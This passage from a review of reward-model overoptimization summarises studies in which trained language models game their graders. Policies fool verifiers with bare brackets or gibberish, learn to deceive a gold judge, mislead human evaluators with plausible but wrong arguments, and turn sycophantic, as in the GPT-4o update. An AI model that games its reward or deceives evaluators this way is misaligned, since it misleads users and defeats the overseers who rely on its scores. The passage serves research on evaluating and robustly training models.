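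The best proxies learned from the labels of all previous rounds. This makes it hard to separate the effect of newer labels from the effect of having more of them, because the fourth proxy had four times as much data as the first. Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the amount of data constant, either by using only the latest labels or by sampling from all rounds. The resulting policies still did much better than those from the first round, though not quite as well as when the proxies used all the labels. The newer labels therefore appear to have been more useful than the old ones, and having more labels also helped.

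When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This variant is the closest to the calculation by Gao and colleagues, in which the policy keeps moving further from its starting point. It isn't a fair test of their formula, because they imagined short rounds and these ran well past the peak in gold score. It does show that a better grader may be unable to fix a policy that has already overoptimized.

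### A strong language model as the gold judge

All of these experiments used reward models that output a single number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, brought the design closer to current practice. Their gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that reasons in writing before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

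Some judges output a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of those that reasoned first had learned to do so by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

As in earlier experiments, most policies trained with judges that scored immediately eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as larger proxies had done for Gao and colleagues, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Neither did any of four KL penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Liu and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the exact size of the declines is unknown.

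The reasoning judges led to a different outcome, but not because they agreed better with the gold judge beforehand. The researchers had measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 ordinary examples before using it for training. They report Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement before policy training | Gold score late in policy training |
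|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, immediate score, with a rubric from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges had almost identical agreement but opposite results. The second had the highest agreement, yet its policies still ended with low gold scores. Agreement tests are a common way to choose a grader, but here they did not predict which graders would produce policies with high gold scores.

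Earlier evidence was mixed on whether a proxy's test loss predicts its robustness to optimization. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust, and found weak support for this. Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five proxies trained on identical data, where the proxy with the highest test loss did not overoptimize and some with lower losses did. Test loss is probably an unreliable guide because such tests use ordinary answers. In the study by Liu and colleagues, for example, the test answers came from other language models, none of which had been trained to score well with the judge being tested.

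The high gold scores in the last two rows are a concern, because Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of these high-scoring policies and found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge as well as the training judge. Both judges gave these answers high scores, so the problem would not have shown up as a falling gold score or a widening gap. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, so a shorter run could have missed the change.

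Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### What a learned gold model leaves out

This design never counts the gold model's own mistakes as errors. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since the experiment doesn't measure the gap between the gold labels and what people actually want. They also note that reward models tend to have correlated errors. Their gold model and proxies share the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned to score quality only from the gold model's labels. If both overrate confident but false answers, a policy that produces more of them will appear to improve. The true decline could therefore be larger than the measured one, or begin earlier.

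Studies that did not use a larger reward model as the expert also support the general shape of the curve. Human labelers liked the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues better at first and then worse, and the medical run by Yang and colleagues showed a similar rise and fall under a rubric reward. This support does not extend to the coefficients, because no one has shown that a given proxy would peak at the same KL distance with people as the judges.

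The published curves also give little information about agreement on single answers. In the best-of-n experiment by Coste and colleagues, groups of proxies raised the average gold score by up to 75% when the labels were noisy. On individual prompts, however, the gold model scored the group's choice above a single proxy's only about 58% of the time. The 58% figure is easier to interpret, because a percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale's zero lies.

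Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores. After rescaling both to the same mean and variance, they found that the distributions grew apart again at high KL distances in every round, even when the averages were close. But identical distributions would not prove agreement either. If the proxy reversed the sign of a symmetrically distributed gold score, the two distributions would match exactly, yet the two models would rank every pair of answers in opposite order.

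Gao and colleagues give one example of the difference. They asked the policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose from larger and larger samples of answers.

| Answers sampled | Chosen answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels or clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
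| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise as the sample grows, while the gold score goes up, down and up again. The smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. These seven answers form 21 pairs, and the two models rank 15 of them (71%) the same way. Both models scored every answer in these experiments, so the researchers could have reported this percentage for each stage of optimization, but the papers give average scores instead.

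The riddle's usual answer is a sponge, which the policy produced within ten tries. The gold model gives "a pothole" a higher score, so the pothole counts as the better answer in this experiment.

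## Tasks with known answers

An answer key would have settled the sponge riddle, because the pothole would have been wrong. On mathematics and programming tasks, a key or test suite can measure the share of correct answers. If a training grader's scores rise while that share doesn't, the error is in the grader. Researchers have used keys to check automatic graders during training, and to check people.

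### Why a key still needs a grader

The same answer can be written in many forms, and a program that compares expressions by fixed rules may mark a correct answer wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, gives the example of a policy that answers 45° to a geometry problem whose key is π/4.

Huang and colleagues tested three such programs, called rule-based verifiers, on answers from a strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers the programs accepted were correct, so there was almost no overclaim. But they produced a lot of underclaim, rejecting between 5% and 22% of the correct answers, depending on the program and the problem set, and over 40% on a set of general science questions.

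A language model given the answer key can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares policies trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check. Huang and colleagues combined the two in a hybrid grader, in which a language model reconsiders only the answers that the rules reject.

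### A better test score and a worse training run

To measure accuracy before training, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two model-written answers to each. They had GPT-4o compare these 8,000 answers with the answer key and treated its verdicts as correct. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on about 20,000 of its own judgments, keeping only those that matched GPT-4o's.

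Fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepts). In the table, both figures cover only the answers that the rules rejected, which are the hard cases. Over all answers from the DeepScaleR dataset, the hybrid with the fine-tuned verifier reached 98% precision and 97% recall.

The researchers next trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on DeepScaleR against each grader, with no KL penalty. At every checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 of the training problems, and GPT-4o checked its answers against the answer key.

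| Training grader | Precision on hard cases | Recall on hard cases | Best benchmark accuracy of the policy | Training reward leaves gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0% | No |
| Rules and original verifier | 68% | 49% | 57.3% | No |
| Rules and fine-tuned verifier | 73% | 62% | 55.6% | Around iteration 450 |

With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward surged around iteration 450, but the gold score didn't, and it fell steeply towards the end of the run. Accuracy on separate mathematics benchmarks also collapsed. The table doesn't show this collapse because it gives each policy's accuracy at its best checkpoint.

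The split also appeared on two other datasets. On a second mathematics set, it came at step 400, and the policy's best benchmark accuracy was 55.5%, versus 58.7% for a policy trained only with rules. On the science questions, it came after about 200 steps, and the gap reached roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy trained on those questions scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its score of 36.4% before training. The rules-only policy scored 41.4%, even though the rules missed about half of the correct answers in that dataset.

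The gold judgments in this experiment can be wrong, because a language model, GPT-4o, compares the answers with the key. Two people checked 1,000 of its verdicts, and their chance-corrected agreement with it was 0.93 out of 1. But they checked ordinary answers, so GPT-4o could still have misjudged the strange answers that came late in training. The fall in benchmark accuracy and the answers themselves make this unlikely.

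### What the verifier accepted

Most of the answers that fooled the fine-tuned verifier were either single characters, such as a bracket, or long stretches of meaningless text. A person could reject both kinds without knowing any mathematics. The 8,000 test answers came from models' attempts to solve the problems, so the verifier's high accuracy on them gave little information about how it would treat answers like these.

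Huang and colleagues then wrote 13 kinds of worthless answer and tried them on 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of the near-empty answers, which is enough to explain why a policy would learn to write them. If the policy solves a hard problem one time in ten and a near-empty answer passes three times in ten, writing the near-empty answer earns three times the reward on average.

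The original verifier was almost as easy to fool. It accepted 23.6% of the near-empty answers and 20.8% of the gibberish, while the fine-tuned version accepted only 10.6% of the gibberish. Yet only the policy trained against the fine-tuned version learned these tricks. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the original verifier's flaws. Chance may also have mattered, because a policy can't learn a trick until it happens to try it. A training run in which the policy doesn't learn to fool the grader is therefore weak evidence that the grader is robust.

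One model-based verifier, xVerify-3B, held up in both tests. It gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and it accepted about 1% or less of the worthless answers in the six main categories. When the researchers trained a policy against a hybrid that included it, the training reward never differed from the gold score by more than 0.004. Its precision and recall on the hard cases, 90% and 78%, were also well above those of the verifier that failed. High accuracy on a fixed test therefore doesn't suggest that a grader will fail in training, but it didn't separate the graders that held up from the one that failed.

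Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of this kind because misleading text can steer a judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite on open-ended tasks, where policies trained against judges that scored immediately ended with low gold scores. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter. Huang and colleagues' judges were smaller and had an answer key to compare with. Size helps but isn't reliable protection. Of two judges with 72 billion parameters, a general-purpose one accepted 1.2% of the worthless answers on average and a mathematics-specialized one accepted 12.0%.

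### People checked against the key

Bare brackets would not fool a person, but in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can produce wrong answers that people accept.

In the first of two tasks, the policy reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The answer key comes from three to five people who had no time limit. In the second task, the policy writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of its tests, 34 on average.

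The evaluators were 35 readers and 10 programmers. The readers, hired through Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question, far too little to read the whole passage. The programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering, and they had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Each group judged the policy's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them, and was paid more for correct verdicts.

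For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a general reward model, built from the preferences of visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and another with a task-specific one. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the suite, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. None of these rewards came from the evaluators, but the correlation between the programming reward and an evaluator's verdict (0.59) was nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

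| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' agreement with the key | 59.2% → 51.8% | 57.1% → 41.5% | 68.7% → 54.3% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The agreement figures are 100% minus the error rates that Wen and colleagues report. In the middle column, agreement ends below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, partly because an evaluator who answered "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer. The last row uses only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by a change in which questions it failed.

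Carelessness doesn't explain the higher error rates either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting. However, the programming result comes from ten people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Evaluators commented that before training, the policy often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, they found its arguments consistent and its invented evidence plausible. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. On one problem, the trained policy's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official suite. The starting model's program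 passed 58.3% of the suite, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies using the answer key as the reward. Correctness improved, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed training reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The study compares only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show when the decline began.

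### An objection to the question-answering result

A later examination of the code casts doubt on how typical these training runs were. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models never saw the passage a question was about, and the policy saw only its first 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Because the policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, there was little to reward except a persuasive argument.

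Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy model that could read a text that long, and had it reason before answering. Reward still rose, but accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance without falling. So the full passage accounts for most of the gain, while the new model or the new prompts were enough to stop the decline.

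Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. But they didn't mention this in their paper and presented the setup there as standard practice.

The objection is strong against the claim that ordinary training makes a policy misleading instead of correct, at least for question answering. It doesn't change the human measurements, which showed that people accepted far more of the policies' wrong answers than before, whatever produced those policies. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming runs had a milder version of the same problem, since the policy saw about a third of the exercises with the end missing and could write no more than 384 tokens. The token limit may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

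### Graders that had passed a test

Both studies tested their graders first. Huang and colleagues measured their verifiers on 8,000 answers. Wen and colleagues had 45 readers judge ten practice arguments and kept the 35 who did well enough. Neither test predicted how accurate the graders would be on the trained policy's answers. Similarly, agreement on ordinary answers had not predicted which of Liu and colleagues' judges would produce good policies.

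The two failures also bear differently on the choice of gold judgment. The policy in the mathematics runs exploited the verifier that rewarded it, and a second judge with the answer key detected this immediately. Wen and colleagues' policies never received a reward from their human evaluators, but what they learned from a reward model or from two simple tests also misled people. As with the copied summaries in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the human judges shared some of the training grader's weaknesses.

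### From answer keys to open-ended questions

These results apply only partly to tasks such as medical advice or essay feedback. A lone bracket is not a correct solution to an equation, so when two graders disagree about it, one of them is wrong. An open-ended answer, however, can become more complete and less clear at the same time, and two competent readers may weigh that differently. Some of the disagreement between a training grader and a gold judgment on such tasks may therefore reflect different standards. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the grader diverged from the known answers at about steps 400 and 450 in mathematics and about step 200 on the science questions, but these figures can't be used to estimate when divergence would occur on open-ended tasks.

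The mechanism is more likely than the numbers to carry over to open-ended tasks. Huang and colleagues' verifiers were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another expression matched it. Judging open-ended answers is harder, and there is no reference answer to compare them with. Wen and colleagues expect their finding to extend to such tasks, but they didn't test any.

An answer key covers only part of what makes an answer good. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that rewards based on a key depend only on the final answer, not on the steps that led to it. A policy can guess correctly, invent the reasoning and still earn full credit. The question-answering policy that Wen and colleagues trained with rewards from the answer key chose the right answer more often, but its explanations were so unconvincing that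 evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

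## Reports from developers who kept collecting human labels

Companies that build chat assistants can't check most replies against an answer key, so they keep collecting human labels on the newest model's replies and retraining the reward model on them. Their reports cover larger models and many more labels than most of the experiments described so far. But the companies collected these labels to improve their graders, and they measured how far a fixed grader drifts from human judgment only as a side project, if at all. Some figures that look like a decline also have other explanations.

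### Two reward models from one set of labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant built at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with mostly 52-billion-parameter models, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers trained reward models, which they call preference models, on these choices.

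They then tested how much optimization such a grader could withstand. They split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. One was the training grader, and the other scored the same policy's replies without affecting its training. A quirk that one reward model learns by chance from its half of the data is unlikely to appear in the other, so if the policy exploits that quirk, the training grader's score should keep rising while the other score lags behind.

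At first the two scores rose together, but after about 150,000 training samples they diverged, with the training grader giving the higher average. Bai and colleagues ran the test with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the scores eventually diverged in every case. In one series, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, and the policies trained against small reward models ended up with poor scores from the largest one.

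The researchers concluded that larger reward models are more robust, which matches what Gao and colleagues found. But the comparison isn't clean. Nearly all the labels were for replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small policy's replies were unfamiliar to its grader from the start. Some of the small-model runs also became unstable and ended early.

The KL penalty did little to restrain these policies. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL distance usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points of reward. A 0.1-point lead in reward corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52.5%.

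The 150,000-sample figure is hard to apply to other runs, partly because the researchers capped replies at 32 tokens in this test, compared with 128 elsewhere. The test also involved no new human judgments, and Bai and colleagues warn that both reward models may fail in the same way. For example, both could have learned to favor the broken web links that crowdworkers often accepted.

### How crowdworkers rated the checkpoints

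Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare checkpoints from a single run, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had used a separate policy for each point on their curve. The workers chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

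The crowdworkers judged that the policy improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. The gap between their judgments and the reward model's scores grew as training continued.

Part of the gap arose because the two measurements used different conversations. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' test the competing models wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues had the reward model score the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions moved considerably closer to the human result. They also recomputed the Elo ratings by counting only which reply in each pair scored higher, not by how much, but this made no significant difference. The remaining gap is a better estimate of how far the grader had diverged from the crowdworkers, but the paper shows it only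 as a curve.

Adding score differences may also exaggerate the predicted win rate. Suppose checkpoint A leads B by two points, B leads C by two points, and people choose the leader 88% of the time in each case, as the scores predict. Adding the leads puts A four points ahead of C, with a predicted win rate of 98%, but people might choose A over C less often than that.

Tests on ordinary held-out replies gave little warning of the overestimate. A reward model trained only on helpfulness predicted very well how often crowdworkers would choose one reply over another. But its accuracy fell when both replies had high scores, as the replies a policy learns to produce do. Bai and colleagues suggest three reasons: good replies may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. New labels can fix the shortage of data but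 can't make equally good replies easier to rank.

### Fresh labels every week

Bai and colleagues deployed new policies to crowdworkers roughly once a week for about five weeks to fill in the missing high-scoring replies. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 44,000 they already had from the initial model and the 52,000 from best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16. After each round, they trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more uniform, so they deployed several checkpoints at once to keep the data varied.

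Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the weekly data. But the newer assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so that comparison alone is weak evidence that the weekly data helped. To control for these differences, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings, one on 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

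So the source of the labels mattered, as well as their number. The experiment can't separate the effects of the weekly labels and the best-of-n labels, because the mixture contained both. Bai and colleagues also think the crowdworkers probably got better at labeling over time, in which case the later labels may have been more accurate as well as more relevant.

Earlier in the same project, a lack of good examples in the labels led many policies to give the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the training data. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers had always chosen the worse reply to continue the conversation, so the data contained many replies to avoid but few sophisticated ways to handle a harmful request. The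 researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

Meta followed a similar routine on a larger scale. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 1.4 million human comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches while they trained five successive versions of a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They gathered new comparisons from the latest models before each round of training because, they write, "reward model accuracy can quickly degrade" on replies unlike those in its training data. They cite earlier research for this claim. The accuracy of their own reward models generally rose as the batches accumulated, and it had not leveled off by the end. Because those reward models were trained on more and more data, this result doesn't show how quickly a reward model would have lost accuracy without new labels.

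### Judgments from people outside the labeling pool

A reward model could also learn the habits of a few people. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues checked for this by judging about 320 of the test pairs themselves. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a rate they call poor. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' data. On these pairs, at least, it had learned more than the crowdworkers' personal tastes.

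That test used ordinary pairs, and agreement was less reassuring on examples designed to be difficult. In one, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other reply is a fluent explanation with several errors, including that a candidate needs "at least 250 electors" (the correct number is 270). The reward model strongly favored the fluent reply. Bai and colleagues had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, so more labels of the same kind might not have corrected this.

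For InstructGPT, OpenAI also trained GPT-3 models on labelers' rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training against a reward model can therefore greatly improve answers as judged by people, although this result compares only finished models.

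### When later pairs are harder to tell apart

Both Anthropic and Meta published figures that could be read as a decline in agreement. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on held-out pairs of replies from three sources. It picked the reply crowdworkers preferred in 74% of pairs from the initial model, 70% from best-of-n sampling, and 67% from the weekly policies. Agreement fell as the policies improved, even though the reward model had trained on all three kinds of data.

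Bai and colleagues attribute the fall to better replies being harder to tell apart. Their formula shows that this could account for all of it. A well-calibrated reward model will agree with people 74% of the time if every pair has a score difference of 1.05 points, and 67% of the time if the difference is 0.71 points. The fall could therefore happen without the grader becoming less reliable or the policy exploiting anything. The weekly policies also supplied the fewest training comparisons, which may have lowered accuracy further.

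Touvron and colleagues found that the accuracy of their helpfulness reward model depended heavily on how much better annotators had rated the preferred answer. The share of closely matched pairs also rose sharply over the 14 batches. The accuracies in the table are Meta's, but the shares are invented to show the effect of such a change.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Reward model accuracy | Share of early pairs | Share of late pairs |
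|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 35% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 30% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **67.9%** | **62.7%** |

Average accuracy falls by more than 5 points even though the reward model's accuracy on each kind of pair is unchanged. Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, so the prompts changed as well as the responses.

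Differences in the mix of pairs also make it risky to compare companies. Meta's reward model averaged 63.2% on its helpfulness test, below the lowest of Anthropic's three figures. But Meta kept the near-ties in its data, while Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest level of preference. Without the near-ties, Meta's average would have been higher too.

Touvron and colleagues found that human annotators also agreed with one another less on similar answers than on distinct ones. When three people compared finished models for helpfulness, their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and it was lowest when the models were evenly matched. A fair test would therefore compare the reward model with a second labeler on the same pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

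Accuracy can also stay level while a policy exploits its grader. Suppose every reply from the latest policy opens with an empty compliment, which the reward model overrates by one point. When two of these replies are compared, both gain the extra point, so the difference between their scores and the reward model's accuracy stay the same. The policy's average score is still a point too high. Comparing replies from an early checkpoint with replies from a late one can reveal this. Meta's routine allowed such comparisons because it sampled answers for the next batch of labels from both the new model and the previous one.

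### Other judges of Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues knew their reward model might stop matching human preferences once they optimized against it. They checked for this with a more general reward model trained on public datasets and had "not yet observed any such divergence". They suggest retraining in each round may have helped. The check was not very independent, because the reward models they trained against had also learned partly from public preference data.

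Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT using GPT-4 and human raters as well as its own reward models. Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT under Meta's reward models from the third version onwards. Its margin was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters chose the largest Llama 2-Chat model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties. Excluding ties, the Llama model won about 53%.

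The margin was thus largest according to the reward model that had guided the training and smallest according to people. But the evaluations used different prompts, and the human evaluation covered only helpfulness, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-4's preferences may also have differed from the raters'.

Touvron and colleagues also found, by reading the answers, that the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines, although the models were improving overall. They thought the model might be forgetting skills because they had trained it only on samples from the previous version. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions effectively solved the problem. An average reward can hide such losses even when the grader is working properly.

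### Reward models checked against live users

Once a product is in use, a company can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to a new model and others to the current one, then compares what they do in real conversations. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report such tests for a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built 15 versions, each trained mainly against reward models that had learned from annotators' preferences.

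Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. The models improved over this period, with the win rate against GPT-4o rising from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. The reward model correctly predicted that the new versions were better but overestimated the improvement, as Anthropic's had done.

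After launch, Nie and colleagues ran seven-day A/B tests measuring the breadth of engagement (how regularly users chatted at all) and its depth (how much active users chatted). Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both measures. The exception, version 12, barely changed breadth (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Version 12 also had an unusually high predicted win rate. On prompts from real users, the reward model favored it over its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while successful versions typically scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations used to train the reward model. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning, aim for a predicted win rate of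 about 60%, and try to keep it below 65%.

This is a rare case in which a grader's most optimistic prediction coincided with a measured loss among real users, but it is only one failed version. The team chose the 65% limit after seeing the failure. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did well, but most earlier versions had also done well before it existed. Engagement is also a questionable gold standard, since people may chat for longer with a character that is worse for them.

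*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how a live test can miss a problem. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "love" reaction on a message. They then compared a baseline policy with one trained moderately for these reactions and one trained aggressively for them, using at least a million prompts for each policy. Users left more love reactions as the weight on the reward increased, which broadly matched the reward model's predictions.

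The aggressively trained policy also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers noticed this by reading its replies. The live test had counted the same reactions that the policy was learning to attract, so it could show that the policy attracted them but not whether the conversations had improved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports the same weakness in a much larger product, ChatGPT. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, within days of releasing it because the updated model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

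The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favor agreeable replies, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

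Two kinds of evidence favored the release. The company's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The ratings were therefore used both to train the model and to help decide whether to release it, much like the love reactions.

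OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new model before release. Some of them reported that the update's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company's release process also had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions should outweigh favorable test results, and it released the update.

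The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gives no figures for the evaluations, the A/B test or the number of testers with doubts, so the size of the disagreement is unknown outside the company. The testers were specialists in how the model should behave, rather than in medicine or another field that users ask about. Because the company changed several things at once, readers can't tell from its account how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

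The experts' doubts were broadly right, while the quantitative test results were misleading. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block releases over concerns about a model's behavior even when the A/B results look good.

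## Stronger judges applying the same rubric to successive checkpoints

Unlike OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, experiments with rubrics can isolate the grader's effect, because two judges mark the same answers against the same checklist.

### Checking each new credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four separate runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. In each domain, they used a weak training grader in one run and a strong one in the other. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge.

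Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts for its domain, and both the training grader and the panel of three frontier models marked the answers. The researchers then followed each criterion from one checkpoint to the next. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader failed it at the previous checkpoint and passes it now. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

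$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all prompts. $N_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the grader newly credits criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the one weighted 3, the exploitation rate is 30%. A split vote doesn't count as a rejection, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

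| Run | Grader's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

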